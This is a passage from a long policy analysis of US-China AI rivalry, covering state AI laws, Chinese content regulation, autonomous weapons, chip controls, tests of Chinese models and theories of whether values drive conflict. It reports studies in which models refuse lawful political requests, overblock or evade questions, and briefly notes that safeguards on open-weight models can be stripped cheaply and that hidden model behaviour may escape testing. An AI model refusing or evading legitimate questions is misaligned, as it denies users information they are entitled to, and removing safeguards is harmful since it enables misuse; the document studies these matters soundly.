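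The Trump administration wants federal law to override, or pre-empt, most state rules on AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and told agencies to consider withholding some funds from states that keep them. He also asked for a proposed federal law that would leave child-safety rules to the states.

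This is partly a dispute about values. The December order criticizes a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that it may force AI to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Colorado's legislators saw the law as protection against unfair treatment.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. According to Mills, California's SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million. Late that year, American developers faced few general federal rules but still had binding duties in California, where several of the largest are based.

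### One question in both systems

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot how many people the Chinese army killed around Tiananmen Square in June 1989.

In China, filtering should have removed most accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen killings from the training data. If a user asks about them, the service may detect a keyword and block the question, or the model may refuse or change the subject. If an accurate answer gets through, the company must remove it, retrain the model and report the incident. A user who keeps asking may lose access. Neither the Interim Measures nor the standard mentions 1989, so the company has to infer that the topic is forbidden. It has good reason to block too much, since regulators are more likely to punish a forbidden answer than an unnecessary refusal. The 500 questions that a model should answer are meant to limit this overblocking. An American company can't avoid the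 rules by serving Chinese users from abroad, because Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets the authorities block foreign services that break them.

In the United States, no law forbids a chatbot from giving the answer, and such a law would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. A company can generally tell its chatbot to refuse without breaking the law. But if a federal agency had bought the chatbot, a refusal to state a well-documented historical fact could violate the truth-seeking principle and put the contract at risk.

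Experiments broadly support this contrast. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activities. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. General caution can't explain this, because a cautious model would refuse all three. The models also reacted more strongly to requests for help organizing people than to criticism of the government, even when the organizing was peaceful and meant to support the government. Earlier research found the same priority in Chinese censorship of social media.

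The comparison between countries is weaker. Liu and colleagues gave four American and four Chinese models 58 harmful political requests and 58 harmful requests of other kinds. The Chinese models' refusal rate minus the American models' was 18.4 percentage points higher for the political requests. But there are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them produce a difference at least that large. When the researchers left out two American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the difference disappeared. American models evidently vary a great deal. The study also can't separate the effect of Chinese law from that of training data or companies' own choices.

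*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) also found that Chinese models complied with China's content rules more than other models did in every category, though the gap was narrower on commercial matters. Counting only refusals can miss part of the difference. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested answers about Taiwan's status, distinguishes "hard" censorship, where a model refuses outright, from "soft" censorship, where it evades the question.

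### Autonomous weapons

The two governments' published positions on autonomous weapons are more alike than their rules on speech. Both say people should remain in control but still allow themselves to build weapons that choose their own targets.

The American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include some systems that defend ships and bases under human supervision, and the deputy secretary can waive the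 review in cases of urgent military need.

China has published no equivalent directive, so its position has to be pieced together from diplomatic statements. At United Nations talks in 2018 it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. In a 2022 working paper it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

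- it is lethal;
- it operates without human intervention throughout its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills indiscriminately;
- it can learn and develop beyond human expectations.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, almost no weapons would qualify. A drone that chose and killed its own targets would be acceptable if it had an off switch, and few armies would want a drone without one. China's position therefore sounds more restrictive than that of the United States, but its proposed ban would prevent very little. The proposal also leaves open how much human involvement is enough to make a weapon acceptable.

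Drexel rated the prospects for cooperation on conflict norms as low, but the two governments' written positions do not suggest that moral disagreement is the reason. Each government has kept the freedom to develop weapons that its rival might also develop, as one would expect from the balance of power. They differ more clearly in openness, since Congress, journalists and American companies can read Directive 3000.09 and object to it, while outsiders know much less about the Chinese military's internal rules.

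### A comparison of 44 documents

A few selected rules can make the two countries look either similar or different. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they gathered 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or form of governance discussed. Two of the researchers then independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion. They graded the overlap "strong" if most of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different views.

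| Overlap | Risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that are hard to interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
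| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The two sides agreed more about what could go wrong than about what to do. When they used the same tool, it was often for different purposes. Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, while China requires services to register if they could influence public opinion or mobilize people. American evaluations looked for abilities that could help someone build a weapon. A Chinese state-linked institute also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it treated the subject as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography.

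That difference persisted in China's 2025 standard. None of its 31 risks is specifically about helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon, although the catch-all item for illegal content might cover it. Siddiqui and colleagues note that an earlier draft mentioned such weapons and a later one dropped them.

The study has several weaknesses as a test of how far apart the rules are. The grades depend on judgment, and the researchers used no formal measure of how consistently they sorted the passages. The two sets of documents also come from different kinds of authors. About 86 percent of the American passages came from the government, but only 34 percent of the Chinese ones came from the state or the Party. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies, and others came from scholars' draft laws, which have no legal force. Some of the apparent agreement is therefore between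 American officials and Chinese companies or scholars.

The list of eight risks also has no category for political speech, the subject on which the two legal systems differ most, so the comparison makes them look more alike than they are. On privacy, it may make them look less alike than they are, because it omits China's Personal Information Protection Law, a general privacy statute of a kind that the United States lacks at the federal level. Chinese law does protect privacy, despite the "weak overlap" found here, although that statute protects citizens much less from the state than from companies.

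The American evidence relies heavily on Biden's order, which Trump revoked after the researchers finished their analysis. Some of the overlap remains, such as federal testing for national security risks. But much of the overlap on bias and reporting is no longer in federal policy, while China has continued to add rules on labeling, AI companions and ethics.

The rhetoric is accurate about political speech, where Chinese law forbids answers that American law protects, but misleading about most other subjects. On labels and companion chatbots, California's laws are closer to China's rules than to the Trump administration's policy, and on autonomous weapons both governments have preserved similar freedoms. The gap on safety rules widened in 2025 without a matching change in public values, and it seems to depend more on who governs the United States than on what Americans believe. According to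 Stanford HAI, more Americans feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough than feared it would go too far.

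## How differing rules and AI models lead to disputes

Differences between two countries' AI rules lead to disputes when technology crosses the border. Congress had little reason to care what a Chinese chatbot was allowed to say about Tiananmen Square until American companies began building products on Chinese models. Chips and surveillance cameras cross borders too, and each government wants other countries to buy from its own companies.

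### The moral values of Chinese models

On general moral questions, the evidence suggests that Chinese AI does not express distinctly Chinese values, but some American politicians fear that it will carry those values abroad. Drexel's *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) quotes former senator Kyrsten Sinema as saying that China "will program the AI with Chinese values".

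*Made-in China, Thinking in America* gave ten models from each country 36 statements about moral priorities, such as loyalty and care for others, and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty can be justified. Each model answered 20 times in each language. The researchers compared the answers with those of about 1,000 people for the moral statements and about 5,000 for the survey. They used a score that is 1 when two sets of answers have the same priorities, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed.

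All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' average similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than to Chinese respondents, and this gap was only about a tenth smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, made little difference. On the moral statements, about a third of the gap came from six items about caring for others, which Americans and the models rated much higher than Chinese people did. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did, although the Chinese public disapproves of it.

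The result has limits. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and that comparison excludes five of them because they refused some of the survey questions. The moral statements also do not distinguish well between the American and Chinese publics. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people.

The researchers suspect two causes besides English training text. Companies train models to be harmless, which resembles the care that Americans rate highly. Some Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the output of American ones. If Chinese companies did this on a large scale, as two House committee chairmen allege, they probably copied some American morality too.

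### Political censorship in the same models

Tests on politics give very different results. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, and the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Such answers were still a minority. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones on one set of questions.

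In December 2025, CAISI reported on a test with more questions, in which another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26 percent of Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. The model showed hardly any censorship in Spanish and Arabic.

The German company Aleph Alpha used a stricter standard when it tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. Only 17 to 41 percent of the answers were balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer. An answer can be unbalanced without repeating a falsehood, which probably explains much of the difference from CAISI's figures.

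Newer Chinese models are less uniform than their reputation suggests. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed the main areas of abuse. In Ozerov's ranking, the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro leaned less towards Beijing than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused, though many endorsed official positions instead.

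Both testers have to decide what counts as bias. CAISI chooses which narratives are misleading, and it is part of the Commerce Department, which restricts chip exports to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited CAISI's results as evidence that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if it presents the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, so a true statement about falling poverty might count as pro-China.

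### How a model can be both American and censored

A model can share both American views on divorce and the Party's view of Taiwan. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* covered only topics like divorce. It left out the World Values Survey's section on political regimes, partly because some of those questions have no answers from Chinese respondents. CAISI and Ozerov, by contrast, asked almost entirely about politics.

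The two kinds of answer probably also come from different stages of a model's development. A model learns its general morality from a huge amount of text and from harmlessness training. Chinese companies then adjust the model on the limited set of political topics their government tests. The censorship is also strongest in Chinese, the language of the users regulators worry about most.

The export of Chinese values is therefore a much narrower problem than Sinema's remark implies. Drexel interprets the legal duty to uphold core socialist values as a duty to adhere to the Party's "totalitarian view of history and morality". The tests support his interpretation on history and politics, but hardly at all on morality.

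A longer-term worry is that countries will train their models on increasingly different data. Policy Center for the New South's *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026) describes a sequence in which governments restrict data for different reasons, their companies train models on different material, the models give conflicting answers, and people and officials who rely on them trust the other side less. The similarity of the two countries' models on moral questions suggests that their training data had not diverged far by 2025. However, models may give conflicting answers and reduce trust even without separate data. Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favorable to China in Chinese than in English. A single model could therefore give readers in Beijing and Chicago different accounts of the same dispute.

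### Blacklists over Xinjiang

In October 2019, the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organizations on its Entity List, the clearest case of a restriction imposed for a moral reason. American companies need a license to sell technology to anyone on the list. Twenty of the organizations were police bodies in Xinjiang, where China had detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial-recognition developers SenseTime and Megvii. The department said all 28 had taken part in repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance.

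Congress had already restricted Hikvision and Dahua on national security grounds, with a 2018 law that stopped federal agencies from buying their equipment. Buying Hikvision's cameras might let Beijing see inside an American government building, whereas selling parts to Hikvision might make an American company complicit in persecution. Restrictions on sales can also have a security purpose, as the chip controls do.

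The moral objection did not always outweigh trade interests. In June 2020 President Trump told Axios that he had held off on sanctions against Chinese officials over Xinjiang because he was in the middle of a trade deal. When his administration imposed such sanctions the following month, China responded by sanctioning a few American politicians, including Senators Marco Rubio and Ted Cruz, which cost the American economy almost nothing.

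### Chip controls and China's response

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, giving both moral and security reasons. It said that China used them to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier, its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. A government could want that lead over any strong rival, regardless of the rival's morals.

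Trump later treated access to chips partly as something to sell. In August 2025 he let the American company Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December he agreed to sales of the better H200 for 25 percent. These payments do not address concerns about a stronger Chinese army or surveillance in Xinjiang. But his administration also made a strategic argument for selling chips. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

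The US government tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a US license for the most advanced chips, because it thinks too many could end up in China. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), data centres anywhere in the world also need a license to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not import.

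The Commerce Department said the rule would stop people from getting around existing restrictions on "sensitive American technology". The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters report, adds two political motives. The department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before such meetings.

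China's foreign ministry called national security a pretext and also objected on principle. Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman condemning "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its own law to companies in other countries. This is a real disagreement about norms, but Beijing has not held to the principle consistently. The export controls it announced in October 2025 on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, covered some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material.

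The rare-earth rules were the most forceful of China's countermeasures. China began requiring licenses for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in August 2023. It banned their export to the United States in December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls. Trump responded to the rare-earth rules of October 2025 by threatening an extra tariff of 100 percent. Within weeks he met Xi in South Korea, and Beijing suspended the rules for a year.

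| Restriction | Moral reason given | Security reason given |
|---|---|---|
| US blacklisting of surveillance companies, 2019 | Repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims | No specific military threat |
| US chip controls, 2022 | Human rights abuses | Weapons and military planning |
| Bans on DeepSeek on government devices, 2025 | Censorship, in a few cases | User data reaching the Chinese government |
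| US rule on chips and remote computing, 2026 | None in the public statement | Smuggling and remote access |
| Chinese controls on minerals, 2023–2025 | None, apart from preventing the spread of weapons | National security |

Governments began banning DeepSeek soon after its chatbot became popular in January 2025. Texas was the first American state to forbid the app on government devices, and its governor cited the risk that it would harvest data. New York's governor cited both foreign surveillance and censorship. Australia, an American ally, banned it from government devices because of security risks.

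As the American restrictions on chips became more important economically, the moral reason for them became less prominent. This is evidence that values don't drive the dispute, but it isn't conclusive. Governments have a legal reason to cite security, because World Trade Organization rules give them more freedom to restrict trade for essential security than for public morals. A security fear can also include a moral judgment. American officials would presumably worry less about powerful chips in Japan, partly because Japan is an ally and partly because they trust a democracy to use the chips differently.

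### Three ways AI's values might spread

Values might matter most in the competition for other countries' markets, since a buyer in Jakarta or Nairobi can choose American or Chinese AI. In *Three Models*, written after he had moved to the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, Drexel distinguishes three ideas of how one country's values could prevail.

The first is "breakaway dominance", in which one country gains a large and lasting technical lead and its values spread as a result. Britain's laws, language and institutions spread this way after its industrial revolution. If this model is right, the United States should concentrate on staying ahead, including by denying China chips. Drexel thinks such a lead is unlikely because Chinese companies trail by only months, and he notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. His argument assumes there will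 be no sudden takeoff in which AI rapidly improves itself. In a takeoff, a three-month lead could be enough for dominance.

The second model is "encoded values", in which a country builds its values into products and sells them widely. Chinese "smart city" systems come with surveillance built in. This method can be unreliable. In Drexel's own main example, American engineers designed the internet to be open and decentralized, but China turned it into a tool of censorship and surveillance with help from American companies. Buyers can also change AI models. Ozerov found that some modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models leaned less toward China, though the original lean could still reappear.

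Diplomacy is central to the third model, which Drexel calls "emergent control regimes." In this model, rivals build up rules and institutions over time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons. He thinks rivals still compete as they do this. President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share peaceful nuclear technology helped create the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it also won him a public relations victory and pushed the Soviets into building expensive reactors for other countries. Whoever drafts the rules for AI could gain a similar advantage.

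Drexel believes that Washington focuses too much on the first model and lacks a clear purpose for democratic AI, which the second model would require. He also criticizes American products, suggesting that deepfakes and targeted political manipulation may already weaken democracy more than American AI strengthens it.

### Competition in Southeast Asia

CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reports that both governments are trying to build AI partnerships in Southeast Asia. Four of the five countries in the November chip rule are in the region, so the United States wants these countries as customers while suspecting them of letting its chips through to China.

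Billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips have passed through Malaysia, according to the trade data mentioned earlier. Its government also wants a domestic AI industry, with Nvidia-powered data centres and local language models. According to the Policy Center for the New South, it wants the training data to fit Malaysian culture and values. These are neither Washington's values nor Beijing's. A license requirement may keep some chips out of China, which is desirable under the breakaway model. But it also makes American technology harder to buy and makes it easier for Chinese suppliers to compete, which is a loss under the encoded-values model.

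Price probably matters more to buyers than either country's values. An American think-tank study found that Chinese models are up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation with an editors' introduction. Drexel agrees that price gives China an advantage in developing countries.

Evidence on whether censorship deters customers is mixed. *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026), a news-agency summary of an East Asia Forum article, reports that DeepSeek's downloads fell from 171 million to 35 million and that users distrust its answers. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. One company's downloads don't measure overall use of Chinese models, because businesses can build open-weight models into their own products without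 anyone downloading a Chinese app. A company that uses such a model to sort invoices has little reason to care how it answers questions about Taiwan.

The Chinese editors' introduction on Huxiu shows how the same competition can look from China. The editors write that the United States can use its control of payment systems, satellites and software as a weapon, as it did against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and that cheap Chinese technology threatens this power. They see American talk of security threats as a way of lobbying the US government to suppress China. They say China aims to shape AI with values common to all humanity and to help poorer countries catch up. They are only one group of editors, but their complaint about dependence closely resembles the American one.

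### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on China, accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Lutnick had used the same word to describe what the United States should do to Chinese developers.

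The committees looked at the home-rental company Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. These companies used Chinese models for customer service, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026). Companies chose the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize.

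In the report itself, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China give four main reasons for concern:

- *Dependence.* The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap, and which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described China's approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and they note that some Chinese developers already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.
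- *Copying.* The chairmen say that Chinese developers used fake accounts and proxy networks to collect the output of American models and reproduce their abilities.
- *Cyberattack.* The newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the Entity List, could reportedly build complete cyberattack tools about as well as an American model whose developer had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier.
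- *Hidden behavior.* A model carries the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and ordinary tests may not reveal them.

Only the last of these is about values, and even that one includes the chairmen's concern about security flaws. Imagining that all the models came from France helps separate values from security. The worries about hidden influence and dependence would shrink, because France is an American ally, but the complaint about copying would be the same. Most of the danger of cyberattack would also remain, because it comes from publishing the weights. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars of computing.

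This complicates the chairmen's first recommendation, that the United States build its own competitive open-weight models. Those models would reduce dependence on China, but attackers could strip their safeguards just as easily. Other governments have taken the cyber risk seriously without treating it as a clash of values. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested a Chinese model's ability to find and exploit software flaws (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

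The chairmen make 12 recommendations. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and they want companies to keep records of which models their products contain. They do not recommend a ban on all private use. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) takes a similar position, opposing both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, The Star reported in September (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

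### Which disputes escalated

On the ladder of escalation from trade measures to nuclear war, every one of these disputes remained near the bottom in late 2026.

| Dispute | First major step | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance in Xinjiang | Blacklist, 2019 | Stayed at the level of trade measures and sanctions |
| Advanced chips | Export controls, 2022 | Rose to smuggling and crackdown, and spread to more countries |
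| Critical minerals | Chinese export licenses, 2023 | Escalated sharply in 2025, then paused under a truce |
| Chinese AI models | Bans on government devices, 2025 | Widened into proposals for federal contractors |
| Markets in third countries | Commercial competition | Still mainly commercial, but increasingly entangled with the chip controls |

The chip dispute escalated furthest, although the public case for it had come to rely least on moral claims. The dispute over Xinjiang involved the gravest moral accusation, but it settled into blacklists, import restrictions and sanctions that survived two changes of American president. The chip dispute probably went further because both sides had leverage. China cannot quickly replace the best chips, and American factories cannot quickly replace Chinese rare earths, so each government had a strong motive to evade the other's controls or retaliate.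 A moral accusation alone gives a government much less to retaliate with. This comparison covers only a handful of public disputes and would miss any secret sabotage or cyberattack.

Differences in values can cause serious trade disputes even without a military rivalry. The Policy Center for the New South describes how the Trump administration treated the European Union's rules on illegal and false online content as censorship, imposed sanctions on European officials who had promoted them, and threatened tariffs. The two sides are military allies and differ far less over free speech than the United States and China do. The dispute reached the first rung of the ladder, and few people expect it to lead to war.

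The November chip rule did not stop the summit either. Xi met Trump at the airport, an honor he had given no other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they briefly hugged. Their earlier meetings that year had produced a $30 billion framework for tariff cuts and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks. They had also extended the trade truce, but only until 10 January 2027.

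## Whether values drive the race or only justify it

The dispute over chips went further than the dispute over Xinjiang, as realists would have predicted. In international relations, realists hold that states fear power, whoever has it, and that leaders' talk of values mostly justifies what they would have done anyway. If realists are right, the United States and China would be competing over AI even if they agreed about everything else.

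### Fear of power

Like Jervis, the political scientist John Mearsheimer starts from the lack of any authority above states. No state can be certain that a powerful rival won't attack, because intentions are hard to read. The safest course is therefore to dominate one's own region and stop any other great power from dominating another. Mearsheimer (2021), in *The Inevitable Rivalry*, says the United States helped to defeat or contain imperial Germany, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union for this reason. Their ideologies had little in common. He thinks China is now imitating the United States, and would do so "even if it were a democracy".

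Both sides of this argument have had influence in Washington. Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan wrote that China might prove a stronger ideological challenge than the Soviet Union, and they later shaped President Biden's China policy. Colby (2020) replied in *The Ideology Delusion* that the competition with China is not about doctrine, and he later became the Pentagon's head of policy.

The 1970s fit realism well. Mao's China was probably further from American values than today's China is, yet Washington courted it because both countries feared the Soviet Union. Shared ideology did not keep communist states at peace either. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and China invaded Vietnam in 1979.

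The three decades after the Cold War fit realism much less well. Mearsheimer himself says that four American administrations helped China grow richer, largely because they expected trade to make it democratic. He says this may be the worst strategic blunder any country has made in recent history. But if states fear power no matter who holds it, American leaders should have feared China's growth from the start. They were less afraid because they expected China to become a democracy. Mearsheimer can reply that they misunderstood their interests, but then realism is advice about what they should have done and doesn't explain what they did.

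American policy turned against China around 2017. By then China had become far more powerful and had not liberalized as hoped, so the timing doesn't show which of the two caused the change.

### Fear of a different kind of government

Mark Haas developed the main rival theory in his book *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* (2005), which Redd (2007) reviewed. Haas argues that the greater the ideological distance between two countries' leaders, the more they see each other as threats to their security and to their hold on power at home. He tests this on five historical cases and proposes three reasons for it: leaders worry that a rival ideology's success will inspire opponents at home, they assume that people with opposed beliefs will be hostile sooner or later, and ideological differences make them more likely to misread each other.

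Haas's best example is the end of the Cold War. In a later study, he found that President Reagan and his advisers grew much less afraid of the Soviet Union as Mikhail Gorbachev liberalized its politics, even though its nuclear arsenal was still enormous.

The first of the three reasons applies much more to Beijing than to Washington. According to the East-West Center, a research institute in Hawaii, Chinese leaders see American support for democracy abroad as part of a plan to subvert Party rule, while American democracy is in no danger of being overthrown by China. A 2013 Party notice to officials, known as Document No. 9, warned against "universal values" and Western constitutional democracy. Because the notice was internal, it is better evidence of sincere fear than a speech at the United Nations would be.

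On the American side, Pavel, Kroenig and Cimmino, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, attribute the threats China poses, including military threats to its neighbors, to its political system. Mearsheimer would object that a democratic China might want Taiwan and the South China Sea just as much.

In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, Haas (2021) says that whether ideological enemies ally against a shared military threat depends partly on how vulnerable their governments are to ideological change at home and on what they disagree about.

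The content of the disagreement may matter in China's case, because a government that only wants to be left alone with its values gives others less to fear than one that wants to spread them. Jo and Weiss (2026), in *The Ideology Trap*, separate two questions that comparisons with the Cold War treat as one: whether a government thinks its ideology is right for every country, and how widely it promotes that ideology abroad. They conclude that today's China differs from the Soviet Union in important ways. The Party calls its own system "socialism with Chinese characteristics", which hardly suggests a model for other countries.

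### The same weapons in different hands

Alexander Wendt, another political scientist, accepts the realists' basic assumptions but denies that weapons alone make states feel threatened. In *Constructing International Politics*, Wendt (1995) notes that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones because the British are friends, and friendship depends on what the two countries have come to expect of each other. In his account, even a security dilemma consists of distrust that states learn from each other's behavior and can sometimes unlearn, as the Soviet Union and the West did in the late 1980s.

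Wendt's example is about friendship between states, though it is often taken as proof that values matter. Such friendship doesn't require shared values. The United States has armed and protected Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, for decades.

Japan in the 1980s is a useful comparison for the AI race. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips, and many Americans feared for their country's economic and military lead. In 1987 the Reagan administration put tariffs of 100 percent on some Japanese electronics. Technological power alone was therefore enough to cause a trade dispute with a friendly democracy, but hardly anyone expected it to end in war. Shared democracy may have helped keep the dispute peaceful, but Japan also depended on American troops for its defense, and the two effects can't be separated in this case.

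Power and values probably each make the other matter more. A state is frightening only if it can do harm and others expect it to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first country to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. This is a purely realist idea, since it makes any rival's success dangerous, whatever that rival's values. But if one country could rule the rest, its values would matter even more.

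### Whether similar states fight less

Anyone can find historical cases that support either theory. Statistical studies avoid this selective use of evidence by covering thousands of pairs of countries over many decades. Researchers usually treat each pair in each year as one observation and record whether a militarized dispute began, meaning a threat, display or use of military force. They then estimate how the risk of a dispute depends on the two countries' forms of government, after allowing for distance, relative strength, alliances and trade.

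*Triangulating Peace* (2001), by Bruce Russett and John Oneal, examines how democracy relates to disputes between pairs of countries, using data from the 1880s to 1992. When the less democratic country in a pair scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of democracy, the risk of a dispute was about a third lower. In such studies, pairs of democracies generally have the fewest disputes, and pairs of a democracy and an autocracy, like the United States and China, tend to have the most.

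The peace between democracies could have causes other than democracy. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa argued in 1997 that democracies were at peace with each other after 1945 because they shared an enemy, the Soviet Union, and found little sign of a democratic peace before 1914. Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that open markets and economic development explained the peace better than democracy did. Allan Dafoe re-examined Gartzke's analysis in 2011, found problems with it, and concluded that democracy still had an effect.

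In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. It would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs, which is hard to imagine. By their measure, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. The result doesn't establish why democracies avoid fighting each other, however. *Beyond Power Politics* describes the traditional explanation, which credits shared liberal values of compromise and nonviolence. Another possible explanation is that voters are reluctant to pay for wars, which has little to do with the rival's morals.

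The evidence that political similarity in general reduces conflict is weaker. Suzanne Werner found in 2000 that politically similar states of any kind had fewer disputes with each other, but other researchers have found that peace between dictatorships is less robust than peace between democracies.

States with similar cultures may even fight each other more than states with different ones. Errol Henderson (1998), using data from 1820 to 1989, found that states with the same religion fought less, but that states with similar languages and ethnic groups fought more. Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2006) found that, if anything, violence was more likely between states with similar cultures. However, neighbors often share a culture and also have borders to fight over, and researchers can only partly correct for this.

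These studies support a narrow version of the claim about values, that differences in form of government are associated with more conflict. The differences in moral attitudes that surveys measure have not been shown to have the same association, and war would not obviously become less likely if the Chinese public came to share American views on cameras and divorce.

### Bombing a democracy or a dictatorship

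In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks used an experiment to vary a country's government while keeping its weapons the same. They surveyed 762 British and 1,273 American adults in 2010. Everyone read about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons and would soon have its first bomb. A random half read that the country was a democracy, and the other half read that it was not. Other details, such as whether the country was an ally, also varied at random. Tomz and Weeks then asked respondents whether they would support a military strike on the country's nuclear sites.

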